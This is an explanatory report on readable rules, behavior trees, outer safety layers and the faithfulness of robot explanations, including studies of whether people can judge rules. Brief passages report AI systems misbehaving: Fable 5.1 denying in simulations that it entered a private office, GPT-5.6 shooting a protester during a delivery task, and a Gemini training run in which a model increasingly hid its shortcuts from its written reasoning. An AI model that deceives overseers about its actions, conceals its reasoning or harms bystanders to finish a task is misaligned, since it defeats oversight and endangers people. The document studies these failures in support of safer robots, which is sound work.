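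The operator can check the skill by looking at its result. Adami and colleagues include conditions for this in their list of skills, such as whether an object is in the gripper or whether a force sensor registers contact. Their training examples place these conditions next to the actions that touch objects, so that the tree can respond when a grasp fails.

The benefit of these checks depends on their accuracy. Suppose a grasping network succeeds 90% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the tree allows three attempts. If the gripper's sensor detects every failure, the robot ends up holding the box 99.9% of the time. If the sensor misses one failure in five, the robot sometimes drives off with an empty gripper, and the success rate falls to 97.8%. Improving the sensor would then raise the success rate more than allowing a fourth attempt.

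Adami and colleagues also let the tree refer to an object's position by a label. Separate perception software keeps that position up to date, so the same tree still works if someone moves the object. If the software gets the position wrong, the tree sends the arm to the wrong place. A program can confirm before the run that the tree makes the arm approach from above the labeled position, but not that the object is there.

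### Networks in place of rules

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Adami and colleagues argue that such a model has no explicit representation of the task's logic, so engineers find it hard to verify safety constraints or add a recovery step, such as retrying a failed grasp. An operator can read the instruction and watch the result but has no list of conditions linking the two.

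Many systems add a second model that plans. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google model that reasons about the scene, plans a task and estimates its progress. It can call a vision-language-action model or functions that users have written, so an engineer could put a readable rule inside a function. For example, a function for opening an oven could first read a thermometer and keep the door closed if the oven was too hot. This protects people only if the planner has no other way to open the oven.

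When the planner writes out its steps, an operator can compare each step with what the robot then does. For example, if the current step is "place the cup in the sink" and the arm is moving toward a shelf, something is wrong. The steps don't explain the robot's movements, and asking the model afterward may not help. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected it had.

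In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, general language models control a robot by writing and running code. An engineer can read this code, unlike a neural network's weights, but the model may write more of it while the robot is working, so nobody can review the whole policy beforehand.

### Detaching a policy from the large model

A foundation model is a large network that can serve many tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior*, Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2024) object to using one such network as a robot's entire policy. If a user corrects how the robot folds towels, the update may also change how it pours coffee. The developer's updates can also change unrelated tasks, and the user may not expect the change in either case.

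They propose that the large model generate a separate small policy for each task, which changes only when the user wants it to. Their method, Diffusion for Policy Parameters, works as follows:

1. Train many small neural policies on many tasks.
2. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into useful data step by step, on the parameters of those policies and the descriptions of their tasks.
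3. Give the diffusion model a task description. It outputs the parameters of a complete new policy.
4. Run that policy without the large model.

Sheidlower and colleagues tested this in simulated 5 × 5 grids, with tasks such as "go to red key". They trained the diffusion model on about 74,000 policies for 64 tasks. A generated policy earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.20 for random actions. Choosing each action by a vote among 16 generated policies raised the reward to 0.89, close to that of the policies used for training. The tests used the same 64 tasks with new starting positions, so they don't show that the model can generate policies for unfamiliar tasks.

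The policies are detached but not readable. Each is a neural network with 75 inputs, 32 hidden units and 7 actions, so it has (75 + 7) × 32 = 2,624 weights. Sixteen voting policies have about 42,000. A policy with thousands of weights isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense. Users might still learn to predict it because it stays the same, and Sheidlower and colleagues see this stability as a form of interpretability. An engineer could try to distill a detached policy into a decision tree, which should be easier than distilling the whole foundation model.

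The behavior trees of Adami and colleagues come closer to a readable, detached policy. A finished tree runs without the model, so retraining the model doesn't change it. Only the task logic is readable, though, because perception and motor skills remain in other software.

In the Artificial Analysis test, each language model practices a task five times and then keeps only its notes, code and other files. People can read these files and keep them unchanged, but the model still uses them to control the robot. Replacing the model could therefore change the robot's behavior even if every file stayed the same.

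### What neural robot control can do now

In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) as its most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Depending on the task type, the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster.

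Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A planning model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google reports a 96% success rate, but the news site iFeng (凤凰网) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, and errors are independent and uncorrected, a container of ten brackets would be right only about 66% of the time.

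General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports tests on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. After practicing, each model attempted ten tasks, each in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

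Success varied greatly between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of these four tasks, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

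Robot policies have improved rapidly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of tasks in five robot-control benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But the best policy still fails more than one attempt in five on most of the tasks, and Playground describes robots as slow.

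Dedicated robot policies may still be better at some physical work. On the simulated RoboColiseum benchmark, four general models outperformed dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one dedicated policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a model that recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions specified holding the handles. Image noise and a partly covered lens lowered the scores of all four general models. The benchmark did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, which may explain part of the difference from Playground's ranking.

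### Are rules obsolete?

End-to-end models, which turn images into movements without hand-written steps, are the most direct challenge to readable rules. They can use details engineers never thought to name and attempt new tasks without new code. In Toropov's test, GPT-6 Astra achieved 90% when controlling directly from images, and a classical control stack achieved 30%. The rules that ORCAID and BASIL learned, by contrast, controlled simple simulated machines whose exact positions and speeds were known. If neural control keeps improving at its recent pace, few people will write rules for tasks like picking up a towel.

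A model can succeed often enough to be useful and still make too many errors to work near people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% success makes 100 mistakes. Most might be harmless, such as a dropped sock, but the owner needs a way to keep the rest from hurting anyone, even without knowing what caused them.

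The model's own judgment is an unreliable safeguard. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) discusses RoboHarm, a test that gave dangerous instructions to three AI policies controlling real robot arms. The policies explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits. The refusal counts are a reason to look for another safeguard, but they don't measure how much harm such limits would prevent.

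Models can also be dangerous when nobody asks them to do harm. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, although its only task was to deliver a package. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Newer models may be safer, but hardware that can't fire a gun without a person's approval provides protection whichever model the robot's owner installs.

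Rules can therefore have a smaller role as an outer layer between the network and the motors. The network outputs a movement command, and the layer passes it on, reduces it or stops it. On the cart, the layer could limit speed according to the distance to the nearest person. On an arm, it could also limit force and keep the hand inside a marked space. Google combined learned control with this kind of engineered protection in Gemini Robotics 1.5, which included low-level collision-avoidance systems as well as safety reasoning by the model, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

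Engineers can work out such limits from a few measurements. Suppose the cart is driving at 1.5 m/s, the outer layer takes 0.2 s to react, and the brakes reduce the speed by 1.5 m/s each second. The cart travels 0.3 m before it starts to brake and another 0.75 m before it stops, which takes 1.2 s in all. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m in that time. The layer must therefore start braking when the person is at least

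0.3 + 0.75 + 1.92 = 2.97 m

away. A limit of 3 m leaves only 3 cm to spare, so it should be larger. Anyone who questions the limit can measure the braking and repeat the sum, whatever network is driving.

If the outer layer uses the same camera network as the rules inside the robot, it can make the same perception error. When the network reports 3.4 m for a person who is 0.8 m away, the outer layer lets the cart drive on. It should therefore use a separate sensor, such as the laser scanner. Some limits need no information about the surroundings. Wheel sensors measure speed, joint sensors show where a fixed arm's hand is, and force sensors measure how hard it pushes. These limits are the easiest to trust because they don't depend on a network recognizing anything.

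Limits on speed, force and space don't prevent every danger. A robot can hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently, or pour poison into a cup without leaving its permitted space. Preventing that requires recognizing the knife, the toddler or the poison, so safety again depends on perception. An outer layer can also be dangerous if it stops the robot at the wrong moment. A cart can usually stop safely, but a walking humanoid that loses power to its legs may fall on someone nearby.

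## How a robot produces an explanation of its action

When a robotic cart slows down or an arm stops short, software can offer an explanation by reporting the rule that fired, summarizing the robot's past behavior, or having a language model describe the decision. These explanations may sound equally convincing, but the text may have helped cause the movement, accompanied it without affecting it, or been generated afterward.

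### What people ask

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two accounts of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video or account, they wrote questions for the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them. After removing commands and unclear phrases, the researchers sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The table gives the five largest categories and the one that participants rated most important. The last column is an estimate of what a robot would need in order to answer.

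| Category | Share | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what it did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | A log of actions |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" | A list of skills and their limits |
| How well it went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | Measured results and a standard to compare them with |
| Reasons | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" | The decision logic and the state at the time |
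| Surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | A record of what the sensors detected |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | A policy that software can run on imagined states |

Most research on explanation concerns "why" questions, but participants rated these 3.58 for importance on average, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Questions about possible problems averaged 4.01. The gap is modest, since no category averaged below 3.5.

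The participants weren't operators. Only 33 had ever interacted with a robot, and four had programmed one. Those with more experience of robots asked fewer questions about what had happened and more about possible problems. Details of what the robot did were the subject of a larger share of questions when participants read a written account (36%) than when they watched a video (16%). A supervisor who comes back to a cart after its shift is more like someone reading an account, and would probably start with the log.

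### Reading the answer off the rules

In the earlier warehouse cart example, the nearest person is 2.4 m away and the battery is at 12%. Rule 2 has fired, and the cart is driving at 0.3 m/s.

When an operator asks "Why are you driving slowly?", the software looks up the rule that fired and the values that made it fire. Rule 2 applies only if rule 1 doesn't, so the complete answer is that the nearest person is 2.4 m away, which is less than 3 m but not less than 1 m.

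When an operator asks, "Why aren't you going to the charger?", the software finds the rule that would send the cart there, rule 3, and tests its condition. The condition is true because the battery is at 12%, below the 15% threshold, so a rule higher in the list must have taken precedence. The software answers that the battery is low, but a person is within 3 m and rule 2 comes first.

An operator might ask the cart, "Why aren't you driving at 1.5 m/s?" Rule 4, which sets that speed, applies only if the conditions of all three rules above it are false, and two of them are true. An answer that mentioned only the person would mislead the operator, because the cart would go to the charger when the person left instead of resuming its route.

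Wachowiak and colleagues found that people named an alternative in 28% of their "why" questions, as in the last two questions above. When the person names no alternative, the software has to guess what they expected. For this cart, the best guess is usually rule 4, the normal behavior.

All three answers are faithful, because they give the conditions that determined the action. They can still be wrong about the world. If the camera network measures a crouching person at 3.4 m when the true distance is 0.8 m, the faithful answer to "why are you driving at full speed?" is that nobody is within 3 m. A better answer includes the reading and its source: "the camera measured the nearest person at 3.4 m." A listener standing next to that person can then tell that the measurement is wrong.

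The software also can't work out the reason for a rule from the rule itself. If somebody asks why the limit is 3 m rather than 2 m, the answer is in the engineers' braking calculation, and the software can show that calculation only if the engineers stored it with the rule.

### The smallest change that alters the action

"What would change your action?" calls for a counterfactual, a state that differs from the present one and leads to a different action. There are usually many, so the software looks for the nearest:

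minimize cost(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s)

where s is the present state and s′ is the imagined one. The cost has to combine meters with percentages. Suppose the engineers decide that 10 percentage points of battery charge count as much as 1 m. With distance d in meters and battery charge b in percent,

cost = |d′ − d| + |b′ − b| / 10

In a rule list, each action has its own region of states, so the software can find the nearest point in each region and compare the distances.

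| Different action | Where it applies | Smallest change from 2.4 m and 12% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | d below 1 | Person just over 1.4 m closer | 1.4 |
| Go to the charger | d at least 3, b below 15 | Person 0.6 m farther away | 0.6 |
| Follow the route at 1.5 m/s | d at least 3, b at least 15 | Person 0.6 m farther away and 3 points more charge | 0.9 |

The cart would go to the charger if the person were 0.6 m farther away. Changing the battery level alone would make no difference. A listener who steps back should be careful, though, because rule 3 sets no speed and the cart might drive off fast. Adding a margin to the 0.6 m is also wise, since sensor noise could make a person at exactly 3 m count as nearer.

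The answer can depend on the choice of units. With a person 3.3 m away and the battery at 17%, the cart follows its route. It would slow down if the person were just over 0.3 m closer, and it would go to the charger if the battery were slightly more than 2 percentage points lower. If 10 points count as 1 m, the battery change is equivalent to about 0.2 m and is the smaller of the two. If 5 points count as 1 m, it is equivalent to about 0.4 m, and the change in the person's position is smaller. The software could avoid the problem by giving one answer for each quantity, or by giving only the changes that the listener can bring about.

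Weighted sums are harder to put into words. Under the two-second braking rule, d − 2v ≤ 0, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s brakes for a person 2.4 m away because 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6. The nearest state in which it wouldn't brake lies at a distance of

|w·x − b| / ‖w‖ = 0.6 / √5 = 0.27

if a meter counts the same as a meter per second. (Here b is the test's threshold, which is 0, and w is its weights, 1 and −2.) That state has the person 0.12 m farther away and the cart 0.24 m/s slower. Few people would find this helpful. "I would not brake if the person were 0.6 m farther away" describes a larger change but is easier to picture.

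### Explaining a failure from a behavior tree

A behavior tree records more about purpose than a rule list does. If somebody asks the fetch-and-carry robot why it is driving to the box, the software can climb the tree from the active leaf. The next leaf in the same sequence is "pick up box", and the sequence runs only because "box in gripper?" failed. The software can therefore answer that the robot is driving to the box to pick it up, because the box isn't in its gripper.

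To explain a sudden change of behavior, the software can compare the ticks before and after it and find the first leaf whose status differs. When the box slipped out of the gripper, the robot stopped driving to the table and turned around. The first leaf to differ was "box in gripper?", which went from success to failure, so the software can give that change as the answer to "why did you turn back?"

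To explain a failure, the software starts at the root and follows the nodes that returned failure. If "pick up box" fails, it causes the inner sequence to fail, then the inner fallback, the main sequence and the root. A failed sequence has only one failed child to follow, but a failed fallback has several, so the software has to choose which to mention. "Box on table?" has also failed, but it fails throughout every normal delivery, so it doesn't explain anything. A sensible template ignores failed conditions that only check whether the job is already done, and would produce "I could not bring the box to the table because I could not pick it up."

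When a neural network carries out a grasp that fails, the behavior tree can't show why. At best, the skill itself reports a reason, such as that the gripper closed without touching anything. The contracts that Salfity and colleagues gave their coding agent list the conditions under which each skill fails, and an explanation program could use the same lists. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a study by LeMasurier and colleagues that compared explanations built from sentence templates with ones written by a language model, for a robot that ran a behavior tree.

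### Summarizing what the robot has done

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, introduced a different approach that works even if nobody can read the policy. Their software monitors the robot as it runs, builds a model of its behavior and uses that model to answer questions.

Engineers first write a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of the state with a phrase attached to each. For the cart, these could be "a person is very close" (nearer than 1 m), "a person is near" (nearer than 3 m) and "the battery is low" (below 15%). While the robot works, the software builds a behavioral model by recording each state, the action the robot takes in it and the state that follows.

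Suppose somebody asks, "When do you drive slowly?" The software matches the question to a template, finds the recorded states in which the cart drove slowly and evaluates every predicate in them. Here are the combinations that can occur:

| Very close | Near | Battery low | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | follow route |
| no | no | yes | go to charger |
| no | yes | no | drive slowly |
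| no | yes | yes | drive slowly |
| yes | yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop |

Two rows match. Listing both would give "when a person is near and not very close and the battery is not low, or when a person is near and not very close and the battery is low." Hayes and Shah shortened such descriptions by Boolean minimization, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm from circuit design. The algorithm repeatedly merges rows that differ in only one value, then picks the smallest set of merged rows that covers every case. The two rows here differ only in the battery condition, so the merged row omits it. A sentence template turns the result into "I drive slowly when a person is near and no person is very close."

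The system also answers "what do you do when…?" by finding the recorded states that fit the description and reporting the actions taken there. To answer "why didn't you…?", it compares the current state with states in which the robot does take the action asked about, and reports the predicates that differ.

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on three kinds of controller: a policy learned as a table for a delivery task on a grid, a deep neural network for the cart-and-pole balancing task, and hand-written logic for an industrial parts inspection task. The same procedure worked for all three because it used only states and actions. An engineer could have read the hand-written controller's code, but a co-worker on the factory floor probably couldn't have.

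The software generates the sentences after the decision, so they play no part in it. The behavioral model is a surrogate, so like the distilled trees it can miss rare states, such as a person within 1 m. It also can't represent a cause that its predicates leave out. Suppose a neural policy slows the cart on shiny floors, most of which are at the loading dock, and there is a predicate for the loading dock but none for shiny floors. The software may then produce "I drive slowly when I am at the loading dock", which fits nearly all the records but is wrong about the cause. An engineer can catch some of these cases by looking for rows with identical predicate values but different actions, since that means the policy is using something the predicates leave out.

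### Named concepts inside a driving network

Engineers can also build the concepts used in an explanation into the network itself. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, CW-Net, for a robotaxi made by Motional, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Nature* published the work in September 2026. CW-Net is a module, not a language model, in the middle of the neural planner, which turns a summary of the scene into a path for the car. The module scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last stage of the planner must choose the path based on those concepts. A screen shows the same concepts to the person in the driver's seat.

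The researchers trained the module on 130 million labeled scenes and trained it to copy the original planner's driving decisions, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who worked on the system, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the module's driving performance was within 1% of leading algorithms in benchmarks.

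On one test drive, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. According to Tomov, the planner was hallucinating one because of its training data. The explanation was faithful because the concept it displayed did cause the stop, but it was false as a description of the road. The engineers learned more from it than they would have from a plausible explanation about the cone.

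In another test, MIT AeroAstro reports, the car stopped for a cyclist every time because a separate emergency system braked when the car got too close. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the concepts on the screen showed that it was not. CW-Net explains only the planner. On any robot with an outer safety layer, a complete explanation of a stop has to include which layer caused it.

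There are two reasons to be careful about the claim that the concepts determine the driving. First, the concepts' precision, the share of detections that match the labels, was only 23% in the 2024 preprint. A concept can therefore influence the car while its name describes the scene badly, much as "person ahead" could come to include wet floors. MIT AeroAstro describes the concepts in the published version as accurate but gives no figure. Second, Kenny and colleagues also built a version in which the concept module runs beside the planner instead of inside it. They used it for a case involving parked cars, where the concepts accompanied the decision without causing it.

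### When a language model supplies the words

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the robot's logs after the event and ask it questions. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that stores the logs in a searchable database, retrieves the entries relevant to a question and has a language model summarize them. An explanation written after the action can't have caused it, but it can be accurate if the log is. If the log lacks the relevant entry, the model may make up a plausible answer. Even with the right information, the model may answer untruthfully, as when Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in the simulations of Bhamidipaty and colleagues. Software can check some of these answers by comparing every action, time and measurement in the text with the log, but it can't check a reason that lies inside a neural network this way, because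 the log doesn't record it.

Some vision-language-action models generate written reasoning before they move. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, produces a few sentences about the scene and the next step, then ten movements, and repeats. In a stove task, its text locates the stove and its knob, gives the position of the arm, and states that the next step is to turn the knob. The text goes back into the network along with the camera image and the user's instruction, so it could influence the movement. But the network could also produce the same text while moving the arm based only on the image and the user's instruction.

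*Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The direct way to measure the gap is to change only the text and observe what the robot does.

### Changing the words and watching the robot

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the written reasoning of a driving model and a robot arm affected their actions. In one scene, the driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, approached a yellow left-turn arrow and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned a stop instead. The planned path's average distance from the path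 a human had driven fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m, using the best of six sampled paths in each case.

A second model then automated the corrections. It read the reasoning as it appeared, estimated whether it would turn out correct, and steered the choice of words if it probably wouldn't. Claude Opus 5 judged 90.0% of the reasoning correct, up from 75.9% without the steering. On 300 simulated drives that the unaided model handled badly, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. The driving model stayed the same and only its text changed, so the text must have affected the driving.

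The same correction method made DeepThinkVLA's reasoning more accurate too. For statements about whether the arm was holding something, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. But the arm completed 78.3% of its tasks with corrected reasoning and 78.9% without. To find out why, Karnik and colleagues ran the same 100 episodes with different kinds of text in place of the model's own:

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed | Movement sequences with a different gripper command |
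|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| "Holding" and "not holding" reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong objects | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| "Grasp" and "release" reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though with 100 episodes the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The text did influence the gripper (last column), but swapping "grasp" and "release" changed its commands less often than gibberish did, so an operator who read "release the bowl" could not have relied on the gripper to open.

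Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release with what the fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated after 9.0% of these intentions, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and moved less than 2 mm after 76.1%. The last figure may overstate the mismatch, since the model can reasonably write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still approaching with its fingers open. The opposite movements are harder to justify. When the model stated an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

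Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a different result with the same model, DeepThinkVLA, in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used ten tasks that all take place in one scene, so the camera image can't reveal which task the user wants. They then changed the object names in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. When the model reasoned from the altered instruction, its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points. When they kept the altered instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the correct one, the success rate recovered by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved.

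The words were therefore only one cause of the movement. The success rate was still 38.0 points below normal, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The altered instruction was presumably still directing the arm toward the wrong object. In the reverse test, with a correct instruction and wrong object names in the reasoning, success fell by 20.8 points.

The two studies can be reconciled if the text matters mainly when it supplies information the arm can't get elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues found the largest effects in tasks where language alone determines the goal, and smaller ones where the scene narrows the choice. Changing object names also hurt performance more than any of the six other alterations they tried. DeepThinkVLA's text may therefore indicate fairly well which object the arm will reach for, but be a poor guide to when the gripper will open.

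In other models, changing the written reasoning can change the action. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which researchers paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. GraspVLA followed the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the instruction in none. They also cite Zawalski and colleagues, whose success rate on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the reasoning was rewritten according to human feedback. *GridDriver* (2026) presents a driving model that predicts its path and its explanation together. Changing the language influenced its planning too, but keeping the reasoning consistent remained a problem. Nobody can tell from the text of an explanation which kind of model wrote it, so a buyer would have to ask for a test of this sort on the particular robot.

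### Consistent words and other causes

It is tempting to check reasoning by reading it: if the text fits the scene and the movement fits the text, the explanation seems sound. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, show why this isn't enough. They divide a driving model's output into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂, a chosen maneuver z₃ and a movement a, all following from an observation o. A critic, which is another trained model, judges whether each of five pairs is consistent. In the ideal case, the judgments R are 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, and the score is their product:

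F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

A single inconsistency makes the score 0. If observations affect movement only through the text, every pair must be consistent, but pairs can also be consistent when observations affect movement in other ways. Suppose a cart controlled by a neural network writes "person ahead, so I should slow down, so I will drive slowly" and then drives at 0.3 m/s with a person in front of it. The text matches both the scene and the speed. But if shine on the floor made the network slow down, the explanation is a rationalization, and the cart may not slow down for the next person on a dull floor.

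Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes, one trained on human driving and one trained further with rewards. The extra training often improved the planned path even where an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse. This is consistent with the finding that new text changes Alpamayo's driving, because the text can be one influence on the path while training improves the path through others.

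Training a model to write better explanations can also lead it to leave out important information. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a language model training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A robot trained to produce reassuring explanations could likewise stop writing the sentences that would have warned its supervisor. Foutter and colleagues used their critic's score as a training reward, but two of its five pairs involve the movement, so the model can't raise the whole score by changing its words alone. The resulting planner did 4% better on their measure of faithfulness than the leading alternative. In *Do What You Say*, Karnik and colleagues instead keep the written plan fixed, and their software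 selects an action that follows it from several candidates. The plan therefore influences the choice of action, whatever produced the candidates.

Another test changes the scene and leaves the text alone. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. Foutter and colleagues made such pairs of scenes by editing images, and their planner responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading model did. The researchers who took away the traffic cone did the same on a test track. A warehouse operator can run this test without access to the software by moving the pallet that the robot gave as its reason for stopping and watching whether the robot drives on.

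Studies of people and robots have rarely checked whether a robot's explanations match its internal reasoning. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies in which robots reasoned about what people believe or want, or people reasoned about what robots believe or want. All eight evaluated the interaction with human participants, but none checked the explanations against the robot's internal reasoning.

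## Whether people understand the rules, and how explanations change trust

A readable rule or a faithful explanation helps an operator only if the operator draws the right conclusion from it. Experiments with volunteers show that people often draw the wrong one, even from short rules in plain English. Other experiments have measured how explanations affect trust, and in several of them trust rose even though people had no better grounds for it.

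### Judging whether rules are safe

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about time, such as "always stay 2 m from people" or "reach the charger within the next ten minutes". Researchers often describe it as interpretable by humans. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone besides its own authors.

In plain words, one rule that software learned from data reads: if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then the speed v must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Each part is simple, but picturing everything a robot could do while obeying the rule takes effort.

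Siu and colleagues tested how well people can judge whether a set of rules guarantees a win in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each of 62 participants saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case gave a starting position and a set of rules for blue's plans. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer.

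On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, but always answering "every plan wins" would score about 50%, because half of the 60 rule sets were valid.

Participants erred toward approving the rules. Most of their answers were right when the rules were valid, but most were wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

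An invented example shows why that is tempting. A robot has to reach a packing table within 30 steps without touching a person, and it has two rules:

1. At some step from 0 to 30, be at the table.
2. At every step from 0 to 20, stay at least two squares from the person.

The two rules are unsafe, because a robot can obey both and still hit the person at step 25 before reaching the table. Routes that obey both rules and end well are easy to imagine, and a reviewer who pictures only those will approve the rules.

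Participants who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues note that these experts rarely check rules by hand in their own work, and suggest that training in auditing might be more useful.

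Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so the symbols weren't the main obstacle. The length of the rules made no detectable difference either, although all of them were fairly short.

The 45% figure can't be used to estimate how well people would judge the warehouse cart's rule list, because temporal-logic rules limit what a robot may do but leave many routes open, while the cart's list gives exactly one action in each state. The cart's reviewer also knows warehouses, whereas the participants were new to the game. But anyone who has to approve a policy must search in the same way for the one case in which it goes wrong.

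### Practice and feedback

A follow-up experiment from the same laboratory tried to teach people to search. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, had 55 people each judge ten sets of rules for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other participants had to support a "valid" answer by drawing three routes that obeyed the rules and won, or an "invalid" answer by drawing one that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of the drawing groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

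| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%. The analysis also leaves out eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy in the sixties unacceptable for most real uses.

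When a set of rules was unsafe, wrong answers came with correctly drawn routes more often than right answers did. The participants who answered wrongly evidently understood the rules well enough to draw routes that obeyed them, but they drew winning routes and missed the losing ones.

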